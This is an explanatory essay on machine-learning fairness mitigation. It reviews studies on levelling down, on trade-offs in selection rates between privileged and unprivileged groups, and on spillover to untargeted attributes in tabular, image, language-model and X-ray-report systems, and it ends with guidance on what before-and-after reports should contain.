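Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and a mitigation method cuts the gap from 10 percentage points to 4. Any of these results would fit:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Fall for men | Rise for women | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only men lose | 44 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 84 |
| Only women gain | 50 | 46 | 0 | 6 | 96 |
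| Men lose, women gain | 47 | 43 | 3 | 3 | 90 |
| Both lose | 40 | 36 | 10 | −4 | 76 |
| Both gain | 60 | 56 | −10 | 16 | 116 |

The parity difference is 4 points in every row, and the impact ratio ranges only from 0.90 to 0.93. Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the worse-off group, as in the first and fourth rows. Some researchers use the term more broadly to mean any avoidable loss to the better-off group, which could include the third row.

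Changes in selection rates don't show how many people are affected. With 900 men and 100 women, if the rate fell by 3 percentage points for men and rose by 3 for women, 27 fewer men and 3 more women would be selected.

### Eight methods tested on tabular data

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured both changes for eight mitigation methods on tabular data. Their five datasets cover income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. Eight of their test cases pair a dataset with one attribute (sex, race or age), and three pair a dataset with two attributes together. The researchers trained four kinds of model on each of these 11 cases, which gave 44 tasks. They ran every method 20 times per task, each time with a new random split into training and test data, and compared the results with those of an unmodified model.

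The eight methods take different approaches:

- Reweighting gives some training records more influence than others, FairSMOTE adds synthetic records to balance the data, and LTDD removes the parts of the data that it identifies as biased.
- Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that tries to guess people's protected attributes.
- Equalized odds processing changes finished predictions to bring the groups' error rates closer together, and FairMask replaces recorded protected attributes with predicted ones.
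- MAAT and MirrorFair each combine the predictions of two or more models.

In the 32 tasks with a single attribute, the eight methods give 256 cases. The researchers call the group that the original models tend to favour "privileged" and the other "unprivileged". These are the changes in selection rates:

| | Rose significantly | Fell significantly | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 19 (7.4%) | 133 (52.0%) | 104 (40.6%) |
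| Unprivileged group | 164 (64.1%) | 8 (3.1%) | 84 (32.8%) |

The researchers' term for this trade-off, "zero-sum", is too strong if it means that one group's gains equal the other's losses. MirrorFair, for example, raised the overall selection rate by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The researchers also report that larger improvements in fairness went with larger losses for the privileged group and larger gains for the unprivileged one. This is partly arithmetic, because the parity gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates.

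A statistically significant change was consistent across the 20 runs, but not necessarily big. Nor is an effect the paper calls "large", because its measure compares how often the results with a method are higher or lower than those without it, not by how much. FairMask had a "large" negative effect on the privileged group's selection rate in 31% of tasks, but its average reduction was only 1.5 points.

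### How much of the narrowing was loss?

Without mitigation, the average selection rates were 48.9% for privileged groups and 34.8% for unprivileged ones. Applying the formula to the averages for seven of the methods gives these results, in percentage points unless marked otherwise:

| Method | Privileged rate after | Unprivileged rate after | Fall for privileged | Rise for unprivileged | Share of narrowing due to loss |
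|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 2.6 | 0.6 | 81% |
| Reweighting | 44.6% | 38.5% | 4.3 | 3.6 | 54% |
| LTDD | 45.6% | 37.9% | 3.3 | 3.1 | 52% |
| FairMask | 47.4% | 36.2% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 52% |
| MAAT | 46.4% | 37.9% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 45% |
| FairSMOTE | 46.2% | 39.7% | 2.6 | 4.9 | 35% |
| Equalized odds processing | 46.5% | 39.2% | 2.4 | 4.4 | 35% |

(Some changes differ by 0.1 from the rates shown because of rounding.)

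When adversarial debiasing narrowed the gap between the groups, about four-fifths of the change came from the privileged group's loss. With equalized odds processing, most of the change came from the unprivileged group's gain. The privileged group lost 2.6 points under both adversarial debiasing and FairSMOTE, but the unprivileged group gained about eight times as much under FairSMOTE as under adversarial debiasing.

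These are averages over very different tasks, so they don't predict the result for any single task. Adversarial debiasing significantly raised the unprivileged group's rate in 16 tasks, by as much as 8 points, but lowered it in four others, which pulled the average down. Each task also counts equally, although the credit dataset has 1,000 records and the income dataset has 45,222. If a method lifts the unprivileged group above the privileged one in some tasks, the averages will also overstate how much the gaps narrowed.

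A higher selection rate can also mean different things for the people in the group. FairSMOTE and equalized odds processing raised the unprivileged group's rate by similar amounts, but they selected different people:

| Unprivileged group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 60.5% | 22.9% | 37.6 points |
| FairSMOTE | 68.7% | 27.9% | 40.8 points |
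| Equalized odds processing | 63.1% | 28.7% | 34.4 points |

The last column measures how well the model separates people with favourable true labels from the rest. FairSMOTE improved this separation, but equalized odds processing made it worse because many of the extra selections went to people with unfavourable recorded labels. Those people still received the favourable outcome, and some of the labels may be wrong. But if the labels are reliable, an employer using equalized odds processing would interview more unsuitable candidates for each suitable one it gained.

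### Why methods often take from one group and give to the other

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell attribute the usual pattern to how developers choose models. Parity requires equal selection rates but doesn't specify the rate. Developers generally look for the most accurate model that meets this condition. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these decisions.

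For example, suppose a tool selects everyone with at least a 50% chance of being suitable, which gives 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The next women in line have chances of 49%, 48%, 47% and so on, and the lowest-ranked selected men have chances of 51%, 52%, 53% and so on. Selecting a woman with a 49% chance adds only 0.02 expected mistakes, because she is almost as likely to be suitable as not. The cost rises with each further change:

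| Way of reaching parity | Men selected | Women selected | Expected extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select 20 more women | 50 | 50 | 4.2 |
| Select 20 fewer men | 30 | 30 | 4.2 |
| Change 10 decisions in each group | 40 | 40 | 2.2 |

Raising one group's selection rate while lowering the other's reduces accuracy roughly half as much as changing only one group's rate, so the most accurate model that satisfies parity will do both, even if nobody decides that men should lose. Mittelstadt and colleagues also found that selection rates rose for one sex and fell for the other when they ran example code for Fairlearn and AIF360. They call this levelling down, while Chen and colleagues call it zero-sum.

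### Who gains when there are four subgroups?

Chen and colleagues also ran 12 tasks with two attributes at once, such as sex and race, using the seven methods that can handle more than one. They ranked the four subgroups in each task by the share of members with a favourable label in the training data. Across 84 cases, selection rates changed as follows:

| Subgroup | Rose significantly | Fell significantly | No significant change |
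|---|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 15 | 41 | 28 |
| Second most favoured | 23 | 25 | 36 |
| Third most favoured | 38 | 12 | 34 |
| Least favoured | 57 | 4 | 23 |

The least favoured subgroup gained in about two-thirds of cases. Whether the second most favoured subgroup gained or lost depended heavily on the method. Adversarial debiasing lowered its rate in seven tasks and raised it in two, while equalized odds processing lowered it in one and raised it in four.

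The second-ranked subgroup may itself be disadvantaged on one attribute. If white men rank first and non-white women last, then white women or non-white men must rank second. A method that narrows the gap between the top and bottom subgroups may therefore reduce opportunities for one of these groups. The counts don't show how large these losses were.

### Leaving the better-off group's decisions alone

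To avoid the privileged group's losses, Chen and colleagues tried applying MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group, keeping the original model's decisions for everyone else. They compared this variant with ordinary MirrorFair on the 32 single-attribute tasks:

| | Variant better | No significant difference | Variant worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group's selection rate | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| Unprivileged group's selection rate | 1 | 31 | 0 |
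| Accuracy | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| Parity gap | 1 | 15 | 16 |

The variant scored worse on parity in half of the tasks, even though the unprivileged group did about equally well under both versions. For example, if ordinary mitigation changes rates of 50% and 40% to 47% and 45%, the gap is 2 points. If the variant leaves the first group at 50% and raises the second to 45%, the gap is 5 points. The variant's result is at least as good for both groups, but a developer using only the parity score would choose ordinary mitigation.

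The researchers also tested a more drastic approach that lowered the unprivileged group's cut-off until its selection rate matched the privileged group's original rate. This brought the groups closer to parity than MirrorFair did in 19 tasks, but was less accurate in 24.

The variant works only if the organisation can select more people. It raised the overall selection rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points over the original model, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair. A lender might be able to approve 33 more people per 1,000, but an employer with a fixed number of interviews couldn't select more. Using different procedures for different groups can also be unlawful. In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids using different cut-offs on employment tests based on race or sex.

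### Levelling down in image recognition

Studies of images and text have found more cases in which mitigation hurts both groups. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested several mitigation methods on CelebA, a large set of face photographs. The models had to detect features such as eyeglasses, hats or a smile, and the protected attribute was whether the dataset labelled the person male. The researchers compared each method with its own unmodified baseline and averaged the results over 13 features.

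Here are the true positive rates for some of the methods:

| Method | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty during training | 73.9% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 52.3% | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup | 80.9% → 47.9% | 72.9% → 44.3% | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| Reweighting | 72.3% → 67.4% | 57.1% → 59.7% | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Domain-independent training | 72.3% → 75.6% | 57.1% → 66.1% | 15.2 → 9.6 |
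| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 73.9% → 74.1% | 61.3% → 59.8% | 12.5 → 14.3 |

The fairness penalty reduced the gap the most, by almost 9 points, but it lowered the rates of both groups, by 18 points for the better-off group and 9 for the worse-off group. FairMixup, which trains on blends of images from the two groups, lowered both rates even further.

The results for accuracy were more uniform. Every existing method lowered the worse-off group's accuracy, and only g-SMOTE, the researchers' own method, raised it, by about 0.2 points. It generates new training images, and the adaptive version focuses on the group for which the model performs worst. But the table shows that it lowered that group's true positive rate and widened the gap. Domain-independent training raised both groups' true positive rates but lowered the worse-off group's accuracy. Which methods appear to level down therefore depends on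 whether the measure is accuracy or true positive rate.

### Levelling down with several attributes

In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) tested four mitigation methods on faces, tweets and written answers to psychological questionnaires. They combined up to four protected attributes and looked at the groups with the best and worst results.

When groups were defined by one attribute, every method did better than the unmodified model on the worst-off group in the face data, the best by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. With four attributes, only one method did better, by 0.03. The researchers attribute the decline to fewer training examples per subgroup.

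They conclude that the methods often level down, but they count any case where either the best-off or the worst-off group does worse than under the unmodified model, even if a method helps the worst-off group while only slightly hurting the best-off one. In the 32 comparisons of average true or false positive rates in their tables, the worst-off group did better than under the unmodified model in 17, worse in 14 and the same in one. Both groups did worse in ten. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the results are stronger evidence that the methods are unreliable than that mitigation generally harms everyone.

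The researchers identify a real problem with measures that compare only the best and worst groups. In their example, one model has true positive rates of 50% and 60% for two groups, and another has 65% and 95%. The second is better for both groups, but the first scores better on differential fairness, which depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

One alternative measure combines the worst-off group's error rate with a comparison between groups, and a lower score is meant to indicate a fairer model. But the comparison divides the best-off group's error rate by the worst-off group's, so it is highest when the groups' rates are equal. Suppose two groups have error rates of 10% and 40%. With equal weights, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325. If a better model cuts the second group's rate to 10% and leaves the first unchanged, the score rises to 0.55, wrongly indicating a less fair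 model. Publishing both groups' error rates is safer than relying on this score.

### Why the studies disagree

Zietlow and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the results on images. Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. If a model makes no mistakes on the training data, its true positive rate there is 100% for every group, so a method that checks for equal rates on the same data has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where the model makes more mistakes on one group than on the other. A method can still shrink this gap by making the model worse for everyone, because random guessing gives equal true positive rates.

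After mitigation, the models that Chen and colleagues tested on tabular data still got 9% of training records wrong on average. The mitigation methods changed the groups' selection rates in much the same way on the training data as on new data. The researchers suggest that mitigation carries over to new people more reliably with tabular data, which fits the explanation from image recognition. But they didn't test it directly, for example by varying a model's size while keeping the data the same.

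The studies also disagree partly because they measured different things. Zietlow and colleagues limit their explanation to fairness measures that a perfect model would satisfy, which excludes statistical parity when base rates differ between groups. A parity method would therefore have a gap to correct even when the model fits its training data perfectly.

Selection rates can also rise for one group and fall for another while predictions get worse for both. This happened on average with equalized odds processing in the tabular study. The difference between the true and false positive rates fell from 37.6 to 34.4 points for the unprivileged group and from 37.0 to 33.7 for the privileged one. The method therefore levelled down the quality of predictions while shifting selections from one group to the other. Most of the other methods improved predictions for the unprivileged group, so the two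 kinds of study do differ, though less than their main conclusions suggest.

### Is levelling down ever justified?

Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the case against levelling down with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than white ones. A hospital can flag more Black patients for follow-up, accepting some false alarms to catch more cancers. If a gap remains, the hospital could close it by flagging fewer white patients. That would leave more white patients with undetected cancer without improving any Black patient's health.

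The researchers reject this for several reasons. It harms people needlessly when the benefit is valuable in itself, and it wastes a chance to improve the worse-off group's position. It can also express contempt for the people who asked for equal treatment. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access, but the city had shown that it would rather have no pools than shared ones.

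One reply is that equality is valuable in itself, so closing the gap in cancer detection makes the situation better in at least one respect, even if nobody benefits. Opponents call their argument against this view the levelling-down objection. Many egalitarians avoid it by valuing welfare as well as equality, so they can see some good in the smaller gap and still reject the policy because it harms patients.

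Others defend levelling down for its indirect benefits. Taking away an entrenched advantage may be necessary if nobody can afford to extend it to everyone, as with the generous funding that some US colleges give to men's sports. Levelling down can also serve as a protest. During a dispute over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the question. Supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed the pause because the county was using it to press for equal rights.

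Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can sometimes justify levelling down, but argue that developers of fairness methods rarely offer any. I find this convincing for medical tests and other cases where helping one person doesn't require neglecting another, but much less so for hiring. An employer with 100 interviews to offer can invite more women only by inviting fewer men. The objection then applies only to losses that don't make room for women, such as leaving interview slots empty to improve a parity score.

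As an alternative, the researchers propose minimum rate constraints, which require each group's rate to reach a set minimum instead of requiring the rates to match. On census data, they raised the rate at which a model predicted high incomes for women to match the men's rate, without lowering the men's rate. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity methods did. A lower minimum, set at the rate women would have under ordinary parity, reduced accuracy less but left a gap between women and men. These results come from training data, so they may hold less exactly for new people.

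Someone still has to choose the minimum, and a higher selection rate isn't always a benefit. A loan that a borrower can't repay may leave them worse off than a refusal. The case for raising rates is strongest when a mistaken selection does little harm to the person selected, as with an interview that doesn't lead to a job.

### What a before-and-after report should contain

A report on a mitigation method should first show that the gap between groups narrowed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 versions of such methods and found that fairness improved significantly in only 46% of cases. In 25% of cases, both fairness and predictive performance got worse.

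The most useful part of the report is a table of every subgroup's results before and after. Both versions of the system should assess the same people, none of whom were in the training data. Here is an invented example for a hiring tool:

| | Applicants | Selected before | Newly selected | Newly rejected | Selected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 500 (50.0%) | 30 | 50 | 480 (48.0%) |
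| Women under 60 | 900 | 380 (42.2%) | 70 | 18 | 432 (48.0%) |
| Women 60 and over | 100 | 20 (20.0%) | 3 | 5 | 18 (18.0%) |
| All women | 1,000 | 400 (40.0%) | 73 | 23 | 450 (45.0%) |

The gap between men and women fell from 10 points to 3. Two of those 7 points came from men's loss and five from women's gain, so by sex alone the method looks like a clear improvement. But younger women received all of the gain. A group's change is the average of its subgroups' changes, weighted by size:

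0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × (−2.0) ≈ 5.0 points

If the gain had been spread evenly, women aged 60 and over would have had five more selections instead of two fewer. Comparing each subgroup's change with the group's average change shows whether the benefits are spread evenly or concentrated. The same table can include men by age and any attributes that the method didn't target.

The columns for newly selected and newly rejected people show how many decisions changed, which the selection rates alone don't show. Women gained 50 places overall, but 23 women lost an interview they would otherwise have had. The columns also help to measure uncertainty, because only the changed decisions affect the comparison. Among the older women, three gained and five lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 73% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the method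 harmed them. There is also no sign that it helped them, and their selection rate is still far below everyone else's.

If reliable true labels exist, the report should also give each subgroup's true and false positive rates, to show whether the newly selected people were suitable. Zietlow and colleagues consider the worst group's error rate a better measure of fairness than the difference between groups' error rates. The report should give that rate before and after the change and name the group each time, since a different group may be worst off afterward.

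A report should give the results for each job or dataset separately before averaging them, and show how much they vary between training runs. It should also state how many people were selected in total and whether that number was fixed. If it wasn't, the report should show what happened when the developer tried to raise the worse-off group's selection rate without lowering any other group's, because that comparison reveals how much of the better-off group's loss was avoidable.

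## Does reducing a gap for one attribute widen it for another?

When a developer adjusts a hiring tool to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates, the change can also widen or narrow gaps by age or race, because every applicant whose result changes also has an age and a race. Researchers call this side effect spillover.

### How spillover arises

The simplest cause is a correlation between the attributes. Suppose an employer has 800 applicants, and most of the women are under 40 while most of the men are 40 or over. A mitigation method lowers the selection rate by 5 percentage points for men of every age and raises it by 5 points for women of every age:

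| | Applicants | Selected before | Selected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 55 (55%) |
| Men 40 and over | 300 | 140 (46.7%) | 125 (41.7%) |
| Women under 40 | 300 | 132 (44%) | 147 (49%) |
| Women 40 and over | 100 | 28 (28%) | 33 (33%) |
| All men | 400 | 200 (50%) | 180 (45%) |
| All women | 400 | 160 (40%) | 180 (45%) |
| Everyone under 40 | 400 | 192 (48%) | 202 (50.5%) |
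| Everyone 40 and over | 400 | 168 (42%) | 158 (39.5%) |

The gap by sex disappears, but the gap by age grows from 6 points to 11. The older applicants' impact ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold. The selection rate rises for older women but falls for older men, who make up most of the older applicants.

If the correction changes the rate by the same amount at every age within each sex, the spillover follows a simple formula:

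widening by age = narrowing by sex × (women's share of under-40s − women's share of those 40 and over)

In this example, the age gap widens by 10 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5 points. If most of the older applicants were women instead, the same correction would narrow the age gap by 5 points. If women made up the same share of both age groups, the age gap wouldn't change.

Reducing the gap for one attribute can widen it for another, even when the two are unrelated, if the correction affects some subgroups more than others. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, give the example of reject option classification, which changes only borderline decisions, selecting people from the disadvantaged group and rejecting people from the advantaged one. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four subgroups, and a tool selects 60 younger men, 50 older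 men, 50 younger women and 40 older women. Older men and younger women are the most likely to be borderline, because each subgroup has one favoured and one disfavoured characteristic. If the method rejects 10 more older men and selects 10 more younger women, the selection rate is 50% for both men and women. But it is now 60% for younger applicants and 40% for older ones, so the age gap has doubled from 10 points to 20.

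In a language model, attributes can also share internal representations. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, which act as coordinates in a space with many dimensions. Some mitigation methods find the direction that separates "he is" from "she is" and remove it. If the direction for religion partly overlaps with the one for gender, removing gender also changes how the model represents religion. If the two are 60 degrees apart, the religion direction loses 13% of its length. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) attribute the spillover they found in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* to overlaps of this kind, which models learn from text that links religion with gender roles and ethnicity.

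### How often other gaps widen

Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 11 mitigation methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit default and healthcare use. Each dataset has two protected attributes. They corrected for one and measured the gap on the other, using statistical parity and two measures based on error rates. With four kinds of model, this gave 120 scenarios per method, each averaged over 20 runs.

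The gap for the untargeted attribute widened in 57.5% of scenarios on average, ranging from 22.5% for equalized odds processing to 88.3% for Fair-SMOTE. These figures count any widening, however small. A method with no real effect on the untargeted attribute would still widen that gap slightly in about half of the scenarios by chance, so the 57.5% average is weak evidence of harm.

Counting only widening that was statistically significant and consistent across runs lowers the average to 29.1%. The rate varies widely by method. Fair-SMOTE, reject option classification and Meta Fair Classifier widened the other gap in 63% to 69% of scenarios, while five of the 11 methods, including reweighting and equalized odds processing, did so in less than 5%.

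The researchers also found that untargeted gaps widened less often when people in the favoured group on one attribute tended to be in the favoured group on the other. This fits the formula above, but the correlations in the data were tiny, between −0.07 and 0.10. Correlations that weak would pass on only about a tenth of any narrowing, so uneven corrections are a likelier cause of the large effects. Two datasets from successive years of the same healthcare survey had almost identical correlations, yet the untargeted gap widened in 64% to 74% of scenarios in one and 49% to 52% in the other.

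### How much they widen

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, seem to contradict the earlier study. Using the same five datasets, they report side effects of "no more than 5%" for five of the seven methods they tested. However, this 5% is the average change in the size of the untargeted gap, whereas the 57.5% is the share of scenarios in which the gap widened at all. These are the average changes for the untargeted attribute:

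| Method | Parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| FairGenerate | +110.5% | +37.5% |
| Fair-SMOTE | +97.2% | +49.6% |
| LTDD | −1.5% | −0.9% |
| MirrorFair | −1.5% | −3.9% |
| Correlation tuning, basic version | −0.9% | −0.2% |
| FairMask | −0.8% | +2.6% |
| Correlation tuning, optimised version | −0.4% | +0.1% |

Both studies include FairMask. In the 2023 results it widened the other gap in half of the scenarios, and in the 2025 results its average effect on the parity gap was close to zero. These findings can both be true, because if a gap widens by 20% in half of the cases and narrows by 20% in the rest, the average change is zero. A method with a low average effect can therefore still widen the gap in a particular system.

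The studies agree that Fair-SMOTE did badly on both counts. FairGenerate, from 2025, had the largest effect on the parity gap, so newer methods aren't necessarily safer. Both methods create synthetic training records, which can balance the data for one attribute while unbalancing it for another. The percentages may overstate the harm, because many of the original gaps were only 2 to 6 points wide.

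Correlation tuning, the researchers' own method, changes the recorded attribute of some people in the training data until the attribute no longer correlates with the label. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have favourable labels. If the method re-records 20 of those 60 men as women, 40 of 80 men and 60 of 120 women have favourable labels, which is 50% for each group. Everyone's race and age stay the same, which may explain why the method had so little effect on the gaps for other attributes.

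### Language models

Chand and colleagues tested ten language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Two of their four techniques remove a bias direction from the model's internal representations. A third, BiasEdit, edits the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt. They aimed each technique at gender, race, religion and profession in turn, which gave 160 interventions. They then tested every intervention on all four attributes, for 640 evaluations. Of these, 480 measured spillover to attributes the intervention did not target.

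A combined score improved significantly on the targeted attribute in only 20.6% of interventions, and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the spillover evaluations. The score isn't a measure of statistical parity, because the models don't select anyone. Each test item gives a sentence about a person and three possible continuations, one stereotypical, one that contradicts the stereotype and one unrelated. Coherence is the percentage of items for which the model rates at least one of the relevant continuations as likelier than the unrelated one. The stereotype score, S, is the percentage for which it prefers the stereotypical continuation to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The two combine as follows:

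combined score = coherence × (the smaller of S and 100 − S) ÷ 50

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If mitigation cuts the stereotype score to 55 but coherence drops to 78, the combined score falls to 70.2, even though the model stereotypes less.

General damage to the models probably explains part of the result. Scores on profession fell by an average of 3.2 points when the researchers targeted race, and by the same amount when they targeted profession. If the techniques had only traded one bias for another, targeting profession should have raised the profession scores.

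Religion had both the largest helpful and the largest harmful spillovers. The researchers suggest that models link religion closely with other attributes, but they also cite the small number of test items on religion. There are only 78, compared with 976 on race, so a single item moves the stereotype score for religion by 1.3 points.

Other studies of language models disagree about the direction of spillover. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* trained three models on gender alone and tested them on nine attributes. All three became worse at recognising when the text didn't contain the answer to a question about physical appearance. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) also trained one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, on gender, but found less bias on attributes not covered in training. The paper suggests that its model learned a general procedure for avoiding bias, while *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* taught models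 to prefer particular answers. That may explain the difference, but the studies also measured bias differently.

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) also reports that correcting for gender and race improved scores on nationality, religion, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. Across all categories, the language model BERT preferred the stereotypical sentence in 60.5% of cases before the correction and 51.9% after, close to the neutral 50%. A smaller version fell from 58.2% to 46.2%, a slight preference against the stereotypes.

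Sometimes reducing the gap for one attribute doesn't help with others. In *Talking Trees* (2025), a language model built decision trees to predict school performance. With instructions to protect gender, it produced trees with smaller gender gaps, including a smaller parity gap. The gaps for parental education, which the instructions didn't cover, did not improve.

### Chest X-ray reports

Bhosale and colleagues developed FairLLaVA, a method intended to remove demographic information from the internal representations of models that write X-ray reports. They train a small classifier to predict the patient's race, age group or gender from those representations, and train the report-writing model to make that prediction harder.

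The paper describes the spillover as beneficial in one passage and as a loss for the other attributes elsewhere. Both descriptions rely on a score that divides overall report quality by one plus the gap, so the score can rise because the gap narrowed or because the reports improved. For example, a model with a quality of 30 and a gap of 4 scores 6, while one with a quality of 15 and a gap of 1 scores 7.5.

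The gaps themselves are easier to interpret. These figures use a 100-point measure of clinical content and compare patients who match on the other two attributes:

| Attribute targeted | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-Rad) | 3.6 | 10.4 | 1.2 |
| Race | 3.0 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Age | 4.1 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| Gender | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| All three | 3.3 | 7.3 | 1.1 |

Targeting gender narrowed the gaps by race and age, but targeting age widened the gaps by race and gender. Across this and a second clinical measure, eight of the 12 untargeted gaps were narrower than LLaVA-Rad's. This suggests that targeting one attribute helped the others more often than it hurt them, but many of the differences are under one point, and the researchers warn that such gaps vary widely when they resample the patients.

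### Gains that depend on the measure

A correction can also narrow a gap on one measure and widen it on another for the same attribute. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, studied pairs of climate change messages, written by language models, that differed only in the intended reader's gender or age. Simple word changes cut the average gender gap on an index of persuasive language from 0.73 to 0.31. But two independent AI evaluators, which compared each pair's assertiveness, certainty, directness and warmth, rated the messages as less alike after the changes. The same happened for age.

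The increases were small, between 0.04 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 3, and no panel of human readers confirmed them. They still show that a method can improve the measure it optimises while a related one gets worse.

In the tabular results from Xiao and colleagues, some methods improved one fairness measure much more than another on the targeted attribute. LTDD cut the parity gap by 29% but the gap in true positive rates by only 3%. Fair-SMOTE cut the gap in true positive rates by 29% and changed the parity gap by less than 4%. A developer who needs statistical parity therefore has to measure it directly, for the other attributes as well as the targeted one.

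### Correcting for several attributes together

One remedy for spillover is to correct for all the attributes at once. Chen and colleagues argue that correcting for them one after another can fail because a later step may undo an earlier one. For example, if a developer reweights the training records by sex and then by race, the second set of weights can disturb the balance the first achieved.

They therefore applied each of the 11 methods to two attributes at once and measured the largest gap between any two of the four resulting subgroups. MAAT improved the results in 98.3% of scenarios, FairMask in 93.3%, and reweighting in 90%. Reject option classification improved them in only 6.7%, and it widened the largest gap in selection rates by an average of 10 points. Including every attribute is therefore not enough if the method is unsuitable.

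The average cost in predictive performance was small:

| Change from the unmodified model | One attribute | Two attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −2.1% | −2.4% |
| F1 score | −0.8% | −1.7% |

The F1 score combines precision with the true positive rate, and the study averages it over favourable and unfavourable outcomes. In four of the five datasets, at least three-quarters of people have the same label, so a model can be accurate overall while doing badly on people with the other label. The F1 score reflects this poor performance better than accuracy does.

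The F1 loss doubled mainly because of one method, Prejudice Remover, whose loss grew from 3.4% to 10.4%. Without it, the average loss would be about 0.6% for one attribute and 0.9% for two. Reweighting caused almost no loss in either case.

FairLLaVA's results also favour joint correction. The version that targeted race, age and gender together narrowed all three gaps on both clinical measures when the other attributes were held fixed. In the ordinary comparison, however, which doesn't match patients on age and gender, the race gap on the second measure grew from 8 points to 10. This version also scored slightly lower overall than LLaVA-Rad, at 28.5 against 29.8 for clinical content and 34.3 against 35.8 on the second measure.

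Correcting one attribute at a time can still work if each step preserves the previous correction. The basic version of correlation tuning changes the recorded values of one attribute and then the other. The optimised version searches for changes that reduce subgroup gaps and prediction errors together. Xiao and colleagues found that the basic version cut the largest subgroup gap in selection rates by 50%, compared with 39% for the optimised version. The optimised version cut the gap in true positive rates by 34%, compared with 30% for the basic one.

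Joint correction can also hide the smallest subgroups. Duong and Conrad tried to make training data fairer by deleting records. On the COMPAS data, targeting the largest gap between subgroups reduced it from 100 points to 17, but removed about five of the 34 subgroups entirely, so their gaps were no longer counted. Treating race, sex and age separately kept all 34 subgroups and cut the largest single-attribute gap from 30 points to 5.

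Models trained on the reduced datasets lost only 1% to 3% of their predictive performance, so a developer could not have told from performance that whole subgroups had disappeared. Duong and Conrad recommend the joint measure when every subgroup is large enough to support statistical conclusions, and separate measures otherwise. A developer who uses the joint measure on small subgroups should at least require the method to keep a minimum number of records from each.
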